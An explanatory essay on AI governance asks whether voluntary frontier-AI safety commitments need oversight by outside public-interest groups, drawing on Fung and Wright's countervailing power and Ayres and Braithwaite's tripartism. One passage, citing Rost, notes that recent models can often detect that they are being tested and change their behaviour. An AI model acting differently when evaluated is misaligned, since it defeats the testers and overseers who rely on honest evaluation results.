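# Do voluntary AI safety commitments need independent adversarial oversight?

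## What AI companies have promised, and who can check them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised governments that they will test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, report what they find and let some outsiders examine the models. Most of these are voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety practice that no law requires a company to make or keep.

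Some of the promises lead to a joint evaluation, in which a government institute, another company or an outside evaluator tests a company's model by agreement with that company. The testers may work with the model before its public release, and might try to get it to help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company decides whether to give the testers access and on what terms.

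People who study these arrangements disagree about whether they need adversarial oversight, meaning scrutiny by a body whose role is to contest a company's or regulator's claims and which can impose consequences on either. This differs from adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. A company's own staff can do such testing on its behalf without anyone contesting what the company tells the public about the model.

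### One promise, and how far anyone can check it

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" here means models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence). Each signatory promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model.

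Anyone can check whether such a document exists, and METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done so. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and its undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers all twenty. Eleven had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. Seven had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR left the other two off its main list. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

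Judging whether a framework is any good takes more work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published ones against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Those scores assess the documents, but not whether companies follow them. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is small enough. The signatories promised public transparency about all this, except for information that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial detail out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking that they follow their own frameworks, so a company could keep that promise by saying that outsiders take no part.

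The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline, and the seven companies that published nothing faced little consequence beyond being listed on METR's website.

### From the White House to the Accord

The Seoul promises built on an earlier American set. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and independent experts red-team their major new models, to protect unreleased models from theft, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish reports on what each new model can do and where it fails. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called these promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues. Eight more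 companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leader could have kept releasing models without triggering the promise to red-team them. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. Neither version created a mechanism to track what the companies did after making their public promises, or to report it to the public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key design flaw.

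Government testing began as a partial remedy. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) in November 2023, and at the Bletchley summit that month four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute that access. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that by June Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, while OpenAI had shared models after launch and it was unclear whether it had shared any before.

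The American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covering tests before and after release. Haven points out that the full text was not public, and that the announcement neither defined a bad result nor gave any consequence for a company that ignores one. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since renegotiated both agreements, in MeriTalk's words, "to reflect Trump administration priorities". On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that the new agreements allow developers to hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it is not refusing.

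A month later, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let federal officials examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* traces the order to worries about Mythos, an Anthropic model. The scheme is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

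On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a two-page agreement that includes outside audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House later gave a date, saying in December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

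### Independence, opposition and leverage

All of these arrangements involve someone from outside the company, or at least someone the company can describe as an outsider. But "outside" and "independent" can refer to three different properties, and much of the argument about oversight comes from treating them as one.

A checker's independence depends on who appoints it, pays it, and can dismiss it or deny it access. Opposition concerns whether the checker's role is to contest the company's account or to help the company get it right. Leverage is the checker's ability to impose consequences if the company is wrong, lies, or does nothing. A body can have any one of these without the others. For example, a retired professor with a blog may be fully independent and opposed to the company but have no leverage over it.

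The table places five kinds of checker on all three. These are typical positions, and individual cases vary.

| Checker | Who controls it? | Is its role to contest? | What can it cost the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | The company chooses and pays it; professional standards may limit the company's influence | No, it verifies | An unfavourable report, if someone with power acts on it |
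| Government testing institute | The government, though the company controls access | No, it tests by agreement | Adverse findings that may reach ministers and the public; no power to stop a release |
| Campaign group | Its members and funders | Yes | Lawsuits, boycotts, political pressure; from a great deal to nothing |
| Journalist | An editor and a publisher | Partly; the job is to find out, and that often means disputing the official account | Embarrassment, and material for others to use |
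| Employee | The company | No, unless the employee decides to | Resignation, refusal to work, disclosure; often at high personal cost |

The Accord relies on a hired auditor (or third-party auditor), an outside body that checks a company's claims against evidence and reports a conclusion. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work and reports to a committee of the company's own board. The auditor's leverage therefore depends on what the board chooses to do with the report. If a regulator required a clean audit before release, the same auditor would have far more leverage, even if its work, independence and manner stayed the same.

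By contrast, no company owns or pays the British institute. But as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, it has no legal power to compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release it thinks unsafe. Rost compared six governance arrangements on criteria from political theory, and rated the institute "adequate" on accountability, largely because it publishes its findings and testing tools, but "failing" on the power to correct. Rost notes that these ratings are one analyst's judgement.

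Journalists have checked AI companies' promises more than their formal role would suggest. Politico reported that the institute had less access than companies had promised at Bletchley. For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), MIT Technology Review asked all seven original signatories of the White House commitments what they had done, and had outside researchers review the replies. But the magazine could not compel companies to answer, and Inflection declined to comment.

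Employees often have the best information, but they are not independent of the company. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and senior safety researchers left. Rost comments that this triggered no accountability mechanism. Outsiders could see from the departures that something might be wrong, but nobody had the job of asking the company to explain.

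Campaign groups are the only checkers in the table whose role is plainly to oppose the companies. They are one kind of outside group, meaning an organisation that neither developers nor regulators control and that can criticise, sue, campaign or mobilise people. They mainly lack knowledge of what happens inside the companies.

### The information gap, and the risk of capture

A developer knows which tests it ran, which ones it dropped, what the results were and how worried its staff are, but outsiders know only what it publishes. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they scored sixteen companies on the White House promises using only the companies' own disclosures. Apart from the promise to report publicly, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were complying, so a score of zero could mean either that a company had done nothing or that it hadn't disclosed what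 it had done. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief would want). Some may have had poor security, but even a company with excellent security has reasons not to describe it publicly.

Even a full account of what a company did does not show whether its promise made any difference. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and one of Wang's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that it was unclear whether the companies would have taken the same measures anyway. In the same article, Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

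Even an outsider with complete access might reach the wrong conclusion about a model. Rost points out that an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and that recent models can often detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Outsiders therefore need skill and time with the model as well as documents, and both the skill and the time are easier to get with the company's help.

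The company's help is a problem because the checker comes to depend on it. Capture is when a regulator drifts into serving the industry it oversees, and it can happen without bribery. Officials learn the subject from the firms they supervise, recruit from them, may hope to work for them later, and come to see difficult problems the way the firms do. Haven notes that private-sector AI researchers can earn close to a million dollars a year, far more than a government agency usually offers. This gap makes it harder for an agency to build its own expertise.

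A testing institute without legal powers faces the same pull towards industry as a regulator, perhaps a stronger one. Developers can withdraw the British institute's access to their models whenever they like, and according to Rost, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. An institute that publishes a harsh finding about one model therefore has some reason to fear losing access to the next. This incentive does not show that the institute has ever softened a report. Dependence on a government is a separate problem. CAISI renegotiated its agreements after a change of president, and a campaign group might not prefer a testing body that answered to politicians over one that leaned towards industry.

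So people who check an AI company's promises tend not to have both independence from the company and access to what it is doing. Most proposals for better oversight are attempts to get round this trade-off.

### The question

If the law does not enforce a company's safety promise, does checking that promise work only when organised groups outside both the company and the government can challenge the company's account and impose consequences on it? A check works if it leads the company to do something for safety that it would not otherwise have done, or to stop doing something dangerous.

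Supporters of adversarial oversight argue that collaboration between unequal parties serves the stronger one unless organised outside power supports the weaker. Some with a related view consider outside pressure too erratic to rely on, and want public interest groups to have formal rights to see what the regulator sees and to act when it does not. Others think evaluators need expertise and independence rather than an adversarial role, and will get better access and more honest answers without one. Supporters of direct cooperation argue that government and industry can manage the risks together because they have the information and can act on it quickly. Others consider the choice among critics, experts and partners secondary, because only binding law can make a company act against its wishes.

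## The case that collaboration fails without organised outside power

*Countervailing Power in Empowered Participatory Governance* (2003) makes the fullest argument that collaboration serves powerful participants unless someone organises the weaker ones. It was written by Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, and Erik Olin Wright, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, who both wanted collaboration to succeed. The paper is the epilogue to a book they edited about schemes in which ordinary citizens work with officials on practical problems, such as how to police a neighbourhood or spend a city's budget. They called this model empowered participatory governance. The epilogue responds to *Power and Reason* (2003), a commentary in the same book, in which Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers objected that the editors had paid too little attention to the balance of power outside the meetings.

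Fung and Wright use the term "countervailing power" for mechanisms that reduce or neutralise the advantages of ordinarily powerful actors. Unions, social movements, public interest lawsuits, political parties and courts can all supply it. Fung and Wright argue that collaboration needs a good deal of it in nearly every setting, and they give three overlapping reasons.

Groups that already have organised outside power tend to resist collaboration. An environmental organisation that knows how to lobby Congress and sue polluters has built its staff and following around those fights. Negotiating with the polluters instead is risky and expensive, and its supporters may lose interest.

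If the weaker side isn't organised, the stronger side sets the rules. It can keep awkward subjects off the agenda, invite only a few participants, or make the outcome advisory so that officials can ignore it.

Strong interests tend to win even when the rules are fair. Firms usually come to negotiations better prepared than workers or consumers. Teachers and police officers are trained and work full time, so when they meet with parents and residents, they can protect their own position while appearing to cooperate.

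Fung later saw that it matters who runs participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, a left-wing party had used it as part of a programme to mobilise the poor. PB Network's *Decaffeinated participation* quotes Fung's view that social justice dropped off the agenda as the technique spread around the world, because the people spreading it often had other priorities.

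### Four regimes

Fung and Wright sort arrangements by whether decisions come from the top or from participants working together, and by whether countervailing power is low or high.

When decisions come from the top and nobody has organised the weaker side, the interests with most at stake take over the agency that is supposed to control them. Fung and Wright call this captured sub-government. If the weaker side does organise, the result is adversarial pluralism, in which rival groups fight to win each decision, as American environmentalists and industry did in the 1970s and 1980s. Adversarial pluralism protects the weaker side better than capture, but it produces a lot of conflict and rigid rules that may not suit any particular place.

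Those costs are the usual reason for trying collaboration. But Fung and Wright expect co-option if participants collaborate while countervailing power is low. Participation then becomes "mere window dressing", and the government may in effect have deregulated. Collaboration becomes the empowered participatory governance they hoped for only when countervailing power is high.

Supporters and critics of a proposed collaboration often agree that it would mean leaving adversarial pluralism, but supporters expect it to lead to empowered governance and critics expect co-option.

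### Why good fighters may be poor collaborators

Fung and Wright make their case in four propositions. The basic one is that collaboration will generally fail to deliver what its supporters want without substantial countervailing power. The other three explain why that power is hard to obtain.

They argue that collaboration and conflict call for different kinds of power. Adversarial countervailing power is the ability to win a contest over a central decision by lobbying, suing or mobilising people. Collaborative countervailing power is the ability to solve a problem jointly with a stronger party without being dominated by it.

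Fung and Wright also argue that an adversarial organisation cannot easily become a collaborative one, for three reasons. The first is scale, since a national lobby has its offices and contacts in the capital, while collaboration may take place in hundreds of towns. The second is skill, since persuading a legislator has little in common with working out which trees to cut. The third is that adversarial groups often recruit with a story of clear injustice and a culprit, and members who joined to fight the culprit may not want to spend years in meetings with it. Fung and Wright quote the philosopher Mark Sagoff on what happens to an interest group that joins its enemies to solve a problem: "it ceases to be a cause and becomes a committee."

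Some groups manage both protest and collaboration. In Oakland, California, a community organisation used protest and disruption to win money for schools in poor neighbourhoods, and also helped the school district run some of them. Fung and Wright think local groups find this easier than national ones, partly because they already work at the right scale and often demand a role in making decisions rather than a particular policy.

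Their remaining proposition is that clever institutional design will not usually create countervailing power. Good rules can make it easier for weaker groups to take part, but those groups come from movements and politics outside the institution, and nobody can count on them to appear. *Policy-making as Power-building* is more optimistic about design, arguing that policymaking bodies should build countervailing power by including a wider range of constituencies, because shutting out business influence will not be enough.

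### The Quincy forest plan

Quincy is a logging town in California's Sierra Nevada, where environmentalists and the timber industry had fought for decades, sometimes violently. The authorities' policy of putting out every fire had let fuel build up in the forest. After a large fire destroyed spotted owl habitat, a local environmentalist concluded that fire threatened the owls more than the loggers did.

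About twenty people, including environmentalists, timber businessmen and local officials, began meeting in the town library. Over several months, an expanded Quincy Library Group drew up a plan for about 2.5 million acres. The plan protected a million acres of roadless forest, much of it old growth. Loggers could take dead wood and young trees from 40,000 to 60,000 acres but had to leave the larger trees. They would also cut strips through the forest to slow fires.

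The Sierra Club, the Wilderness Society, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the National Audubon Society all opposed the plan, although a local Audubon chapter supported it. The national groups worried mainly about precedent. Michael McCloskey, the Sierra Club's chairman, had explained this worry in a memo to the club's board. High Country News reprinted the memo as *The skeptic* (1996), noting that it was not the club's official position. McCloskey thought industry preferred local forums because it could train experts to master them and pressure communities in ways that did not work nationally. Quincy had capable environmentalists, but many other places had few or none.

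The national groups persuaded Senator Barbara Boxer to withdraw her support, but Congress passed the plan in 1998 as part of a large spending bill.

Fung and Wright use the dispute to show how two groups of environmentalists could read one plan in opposite ways. Those in Quincy may have been right that they were strong enough to bargain on fair terms, and the national groups may also have been right that the plan was the first step towards thousands of local negotiations that industry would dominate.

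Quincy is a clear example of adversarial organisations resisting collaboration, and it fits the claim that collaboration works where the weaker side has organised. But Fung and Wright's account ends when the law passes, so their evidence of success is an agreement and a statute, and they do not show that the owls did better or that the fires became less severe. They also admit that a plan like Quincy's tends to arise where local countervailing power already exists, so it is not evidence of what would happen if collaboration became the general rule.

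### Habitat planning, where the rule was general

To explore that question, they look at habitat conservation plans. The Endangered Species Act forbids harming protected animals, but a landowner or developer can get permission for some harm by agreeing to a plan that conserves the species' habitat. These plans spread across the United States, including to places with no equivalent of the Quincy environmentalists.

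Some plans had wide participation and sound science, while others had neither. National environmental groups mostly did not campaign for better planning. Fung and Wright say this may be why the Department of the Interior did little to open the process to the public or to check that developers kept to their agreements. They conclude that the country had moved from strict enforcement, backed by organised environmentalists, to collaboration with little power behind it.

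The contrast with Quincy is suggestive, but Fung and Wright do not measure the strength of local environmental groups and compare it with the quality of the plans. They call the link a working hypothesis and say that very little is known about why some plans succeed.

Cohen and Rogers read habitat planning differently. They point out that developers took part because the Endangered Species Act exposed them to lawsuits and to tougher rules if they refused, a threat they call "a big stick". On their reading, the statute already supplied countervailing power. Both accounts could be right, since a legal threat could make developers take part without making the resulting plan any good. But they lead to different advice. Fung and Wright would organise local environmentalists, while someone persuaded by Cohen and Rogers might put more effort into protecting the Act.

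### How much the cases can prove

Cohen and Rogers also complained that the book's editors had "sampled on a dependent variable", meaning they chose cases because these illustrated the model. Cases chosen this way can show that something is possible, but not what caused it. Porto Alegre's budget, for example, seems to have become fairer to poor neighbourhoods after residents began to take part, but the Workers' Party ran the city throughout. To separate the effects of participation and party rule, a researcher would need cities where the party governed without participatory budgeting, or where the budgeting continued under other parties.

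Cohen and Rogers criticised the main case studies, but the epilogue has the same weakness. Fung and Wright acknowledge that they chose its examples to support their propositions. They describe their last main discussion, on where collaborative countervailing power might come from, as more speculative. They suggest it could come from local adversarial groups, political parties, and national organisations that slowly change their ways.

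Ansell and Gash reviewed a larger collection of 137 cases in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2007), but it did not settle the matter. American examples and natural resource disputes were overrepresented. They had hoped to test the cases statistically, but gave up because the original researchers described things in incompatible ways and left out too much information. In the model they built instead, imbalances of power and resources are one influence on success, along with the history of conflict between the parties, their incentives to take part, leadership and the design of the forum. This is much weaker than the claim that collaboration generally fails without countervailing power.

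Fung and Wright themselves accept, in a note, that real collaboration can happen without countervailing power if the participants have no deep conflict of interest, or if the powerful side decides for moral reasons not to use its strength. They think politics is rarely so benign. But this exception, combined with a definition of countervailing power broad enough to include courts and political parties, makes the theory hard to refute, because when a collaboration goes well, someone can usually find either something that restrained the powerful side or a reason it chose to hold back.

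The theory is more useful for asking who wrote the rules of a particular arrangement, who can ignore the outcome, and what the weaker side could do if talks failed.

### From forests to AI laboratories

Fung and Wright's cases involve people affected by the decisions, such as loggers, parents, residents and employees. A testing agreement between an AI company and a government institute doesn't include such people. By Ansell and Gash's definitions, it is closer to a public-private partnership, an agreement to carry out a task, than to collaborative governance, where the parties make decisions together in a formal forum.

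Earlier in the epilogue, Fung and Wright call top-down collaboration of this kind "expert/elite problem-solving", but they don't include it in their four regimes. They concentrate on participatory schemes and never work out how expert collaboration would differ with and without strong outside groups. They do say, however, that a participatory scheme is likely to turn into expert collaboration when the weaker side lacks power. On that view, AI testing agreements are already the kind of collaboration that a failed participatory scheme would become.

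The point about who writes the rules applies well to AI safety, because companies set their own risk thresholds under the Seoul commitments and can treat the UK AI Security Institute's findings as advice.

The claim that strong interests win even under fair rules applies less well to governments than to parents on a school council, because a government can pass laws and refuse to buy a company's products. But it lacks the developer's knowledge of the model and, while testing remains voluntary, has no hold over a developer that withdraws. Cohen and Rogers similarly argue that firms able to move their investment elsewhere at almost no cost are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoned argument with their workers about labour standards.

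Adversarial groups' resistance to collaboration matters least in the case of AI. The Sierra Club risked losing strict national rules by collaborating, whereas AI campaigners have far less law to defend, and the testing agreements do not offer them a role they could refuse.

Supporters of joint testing could reply that AI falls under Fung and Wright's exception because governments and developers may have no deep conflict, since neither wants a model to help someone build a biological weapon. That is plausible for a narrow technical question, such as whether a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, but much less plausible for the decision that follows, because a delayed release costs the company money and a published failure embarrasses it. In *Practice–Thought–Practice* (2003), another commentary in the same book, Jane Mansbridge argues that talk of the common good can hide conflicts like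 these, and that participants need to be able to state their own interests openly.

Cohen and Rogers also consider whether uncertainty could lead the strong to cooperate. A powerful party that is unsure where its interests lie, in a situation that keeps changing, may need information from weaker parties and may have to offer them reasons to get it. AI fits this description better than most industries. But they think the uncertainty would have to be so deep that differences in power stopped mattering, which they call "a very special case". Those differences still matter in AI, because a developer that is unsure what its model can do still decides who gets to examine it.

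The epilogue's closest match to AI companies is its discussion of workplace discrimination. After American civil rights law had dealt with the most blatant kinds, some employers worked with their staff to try to solve subtler problems. At the accounting firm Deloitte and Touche, task forces investigated why women were not hired and promoted as men were. Management adopted many of their recommendations, the share of women among senior managers and partners rose sharply, and fewer employees of either sex left. Other employers did as little as they could. The legal scholar Susan Bisom-Rapp argued that courts were protecting employers who had set up a grievance procedure and offered diversity training, although neither did much about subtle discrimination.

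Fung and Wright credit supportive management at Deloitte and mention no outside group. They doubt that reluctant employers would follow without pressure. AI companies also responded unevenly to the Seoul commitments. But the pressure Fung and Wright have in mind could come from judges or new laws as well as from movements and professional groups. Their theory therefore supports the need for some outside power over AI companies, but it doesn't show that campaign groups have to supply it.

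### Who wants counterpower in AI

AI companies have also tried something closer to the schemes in Fung and Wright's book. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, Meta piloted citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI funded research into democratic ways of governing AI. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor (2024) argue that such exercises leave the company in control of the questions and of what happens to the answers, which Fung and Wright would recognise as co-option. They cite interviews with AI practitioners which suggest that commercial laboratories prefer quick consultations on narrow points to involving the public in setting the agenda.

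Cohen and Suzor want what they call contestability, meaning that people outside the company can challenge its decisions and the system responds when they do. They do not want to abolish consultation. They think contestability has three requirements.

People need to be able to organise, but most existing procedures for appealing against an AI system's decision deal with one person's complaint at a time, so Cohen and Suzor want formal routes for groups. Lawmakers could let public interest groups negotiate ground rules directly with companies, or help people form cooperatives that bargain over the use of their data. Technical standards bodies, which industry has long dominated, could open the post of chair to challenge and let members publish dissenting opinions. Tripartism would go further by giving public interest groups standing rights beside the regulator.

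Power also needs to be divided among many people who can check one another. Cohen and Suzor cite OpenAI as a warning. Its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, then gave way when investors and staff demanded his return. They blame the board partly for not explaining its decision, and suggest that a body with the power to remove someone outright has little formal incentive to give reasons. They favour several semi-independent checkers inside and outside a company, such as safety auditors and ethics boards, with protection against dismissal. Fung and Wright's theory suggests another explanation, that the board lost despite having the formal rules on its side because investors and staff had more bargaining power.

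Outsiders need information that the company does not control. Cohen and Suzor propose that companies rotate their auditors, that auditors sell no other services to the companies they audit, and that audit reports be public apart from limited redactions. They also want public databases of AI incidents and a right to request information from companies, modelled on freedom of information law.

Cohen and Suzor's best example of many channels working together comes from Australia's "robodebt" scheme, in which the government unlawfully claimed debts from people on welfare. Complaints, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman and several parliamentary inquiries helped to expose it. Cohen and Suzor offer no comparable case of contestability making an AI developer's models safer, and they call for more experiments.

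Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro, two academics from Sciences Po, wrote *Civil Society* (2025) for the online magazine Tech Policy Press after that year's AI summit in Paris. They describe governments as stuck in a dilemma in which each might gain from common rules but is tempted to side with its AI companies in the hope of growth. They see civil society as an extra player that could break the deadlock, and they ask for shared methods that produce comparable results across borders, alliances with regulators who favour rules, and lasting funding that protects the groups' independence. The alliances could weaken that independence, since a group that relies on a regulator for influence may hesitate to criticise it.

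The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, held a workshop on AI and countervailing power in November 2024. Ibison reports in *AI and countervailing power in the UK* that the foundation listed eight sources of such power: government, civil society, academia, workers, market competition, the media and whistleblowers, investment, and corporate governance. Some participants objected to including the government, which they thought too secretive about its own use of AI. Participants agreed that secrecy and lack of money held back every source on the list. Their proposed next steps included pushing for transparency, funding the groups involved, and perhaps persuading the state to set up a Digital Civil Society Observatory.

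They put most weight on finding a single demand. Children's charities, fraud victims and bereaved families could all support Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 because its central idea, that platforms owe their users a duty of care, was easy to understand. Workshop participants could not agree on an equivalent for AI, or even on whether to address people as workers, consumers or sources of data.

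Fung and Wright associate simple demands with adversarial power. Such a demand might help a coalition win a law, but it would not give anyone the skill to examine a model or argue with a company about what a test result means. Ibison's account does not specify who would supply that skill, and the foundation has since closed the programme that ran the workshop.

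## The case for giving public interest groups formal rights

Fung and Wright doubted that clever rules could create countervailing power. A decade earlier, in *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) had proposed using the law to create some of it by giving a public interest group formal rights alongside the regulator and the firm, an arrangement they called tripartism.

They thought regulators did best by starting with persuasion and keeping severe penalties in reserve. But they also thought that a regulator on good terms with an industry was easier to capture, so they wanted a third party to take part.

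### Why cooperation makes capture easier

The argument begins with a game that John Scholz used to describe pollution control. A factory can cooperate by cutting pollution in whatever way works best, or it can evade the rules. The regulator can overlook technical breaches or enforce every rule to the letter. Scholz gives illustrative figures for the tons of sulphur kept out of the air and the cost to the factory each year.

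| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Factory cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

A factory and its regulator both do better when they cooperate than when they fight, but each gains in the short run by not cooperating, whatever the other does. A factory with a flexible regulator saves $1 million by cheating, and a regulator with a cooperative factory removes another 25 tons by insisting on equipment the factory had found a way to do without. If they meet only once, they will probably fight. If they expect to keep meeting, cooperation can last, because each can cooperate as long as the other does and retaliate when it stops (a strategy called tit for tat).

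Repeated contact between firms and inspectors also makes corruption easier. A firm can gradually find out whether an inspector is open to favours, and a bribe is worth more if the same inspector will be back next year. By analogy, Ayres and Braithwaite say they would look for police corruption in vice squads, which deal with the same brothels and gambling operators for years, before looking among burglary detectives.

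Braithwaite had already found this ambiguity in a study of 96 Australian regulators with Peter Grabosky. Agencies were more likely to avoid prosecuting when they supervised few companies, covered a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired many of them from the industry. These conditions help people learn to cooperate but also help a firm capture its regulator, so the finding fits either explanation. Government testing of AI models meets at least two of the conditions, since an institute deals with a handful of developers in one industry.

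The usual defences against regulatory capture also make it harder for regulators and companies to cooperate. Inspectors who rotate or cover many industries don't spend long enough with any one company to build trust, and inspectors tied to a rulebook can't accept a solution better than the one in the rules. Tripartism would leave the same officials in place, with wide discretion, and let public interest groups monitor how they use it.

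### How much sympathy is too much

A regulator can also care too little about how much its demands burden a firm. Ayres and Braithwaite model this by giving the regulator a payoff of α times the firm's payoff plus (1 − α) times its own. At α = 0 the regulator ignores the firm's interests, and at α = 1 it wants whatever the firm wants.

Suppose both sides' payoffs are symmetrical and measured on one scale. Each side gets T for exploiting a cooperative partner, R when both cooperate, P when both fight, and S when the other side exploits it, with T > R > P > S. If α is the weight the regulator gives the firm's payoff, the regulator stops exploiting a cooperative firm when αS + (1 − α)T < R, or equivalently when α exceeds (T − R)/(T − S). This threshold is always below one half because the model assumes that cooperation produces the most in total (2R > T + S). If the two sides had been fighting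 and now cooperate, everyone gains, which Ayres and Braithwaite call efficient capture.

But a regulator that sympathises with the firm may also stop punishing it for cheating. This happens when α, the weight the regulator gives the firm's payoff, is high enough that αT + (1 − α)S > P, or α > (P − S)/(T − S). With made-up payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 for T, R, P and S, the regulator stops being needlessly harsh at α = 0.2 and starts to tolerate cheating only at 0.4, so sympathy between those levels helps. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it starts to tolerate cheating at 0.2 but stays needlessly harsh until 0.4.

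Ayres and Braithwaite thought real regulators mostly erred towards tolerance. A third of the 96 Australian agencies had not prosecuted anyone in three years.

### What the group would be entitled to

Tripartism would give the public interest group three rights. The group and all its members could see everything the regulator sees. The group could take part when the regulator and the firm negotiate a deal. It could also sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

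Workplace safety is the simplest example. Workers elect a representative who tours the site with the government inspector, attends the closing meeting, gets a copy of the report, and can take the employer to court if the inspector lets a dangerous machine keep running. Most Australian states had recently moved toward this model. Victoria had 14,000 safety representatives and 200 government inspectors.

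Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups to go to court rarely, because lawsuits are expensive and come after the important decisions. But they thought nobody would take a group seriously in negotiations unless it could sue. They would also accept groups that aren't charities, such as a trade union on safety, car rental companies on the quality of cars, or flour millers on the price of wheat, because each has a reason to object to a cosy deal between regulator and industry and knows enough to spot one.

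These rights make capture more expensive. If any group with standing can take a cheating firm to court, the firm has to win over every such group as well as the regulator. If there are N groups and each costs as much to win over as the regulator, an amount L, the cost of capture rises from L to (N + 1)L, while the firm's gain from cheating stays the same.

Giving a public interest group a seat in negotiations matters even if the regulator is honest. The firm will bargain for less than the law requires while an honest regulator asks for what it requires, so they are likely to settle below it. A group that asks for more than the law requires pulls the result back towards it. The group would do harm only if its demands were far more extreme than the firm's and it had similar bargaining power, which Ayres and Braithwaite thought very unlikely.

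They designed all this for carrying out laws that a legislature had already settled, and thought writing new rules would need wider participation than one group could provide. They accepted that legal rights do little for a group with no money or expertise, so they wanted the state to help pay for lawyers and technical advisers. Writing about developing countries, Braithwaite (2005) later suggested that non-governmental organisations could make up for regulators' limited capacity, and that fees for successful private prosecutions might encourage some enforcement.

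### A game with a regulator, a firm and a group

An invented example shows how good a group has to be at finding things out. Its numbers are arbitrary and measure money, embarrassment and inconvenience on a single scale.

A firm saves 10 by skipping a safety test. The regulator gains 4 by tolerating this, because it stays on good terms with the firm, but only 1 by enforcing the rule and making the firm run the test. With nobody else watching, the regulator tolerates the evasion and the firm skips the test.

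Now add a group that exposes an evasion with probability p. Exposure costs the firm 25 and the regulator 8.

- Tolerating the evasion is now worth 4 − 8p to the regulator, and enforcing is still worth 1. The regulator therefore enforces when p exceeds 0.375.
- If the regulator does nothing, skipping the test is worth 10 − 25p to the firm, and running it is worth 0. Exposure alone therefore deters the firm when p exceeds 0.4.

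When the probability of exposure is between 0.375 and 0.4, the firm would still skip the test and risk exposure by the group, but the regulator is worried enough about its own reputation to make the firm run it. Below 0.375, the group changes nothing. The damage from exposure also matters. If the damage to the firm were less than 10, even certain exposure would not deter it, and if the damage to the regulator were less than 3, the regulator would never enforce.

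Groups also make mistakes. Suppose the group falsely accuses a firm that ran the test with probability q, and that a false accusation also costs the firm 25. The firm's expected payoff from running the test is then −25q, so exposure deters it from skipping the test only if p − q exceeds 0.4.

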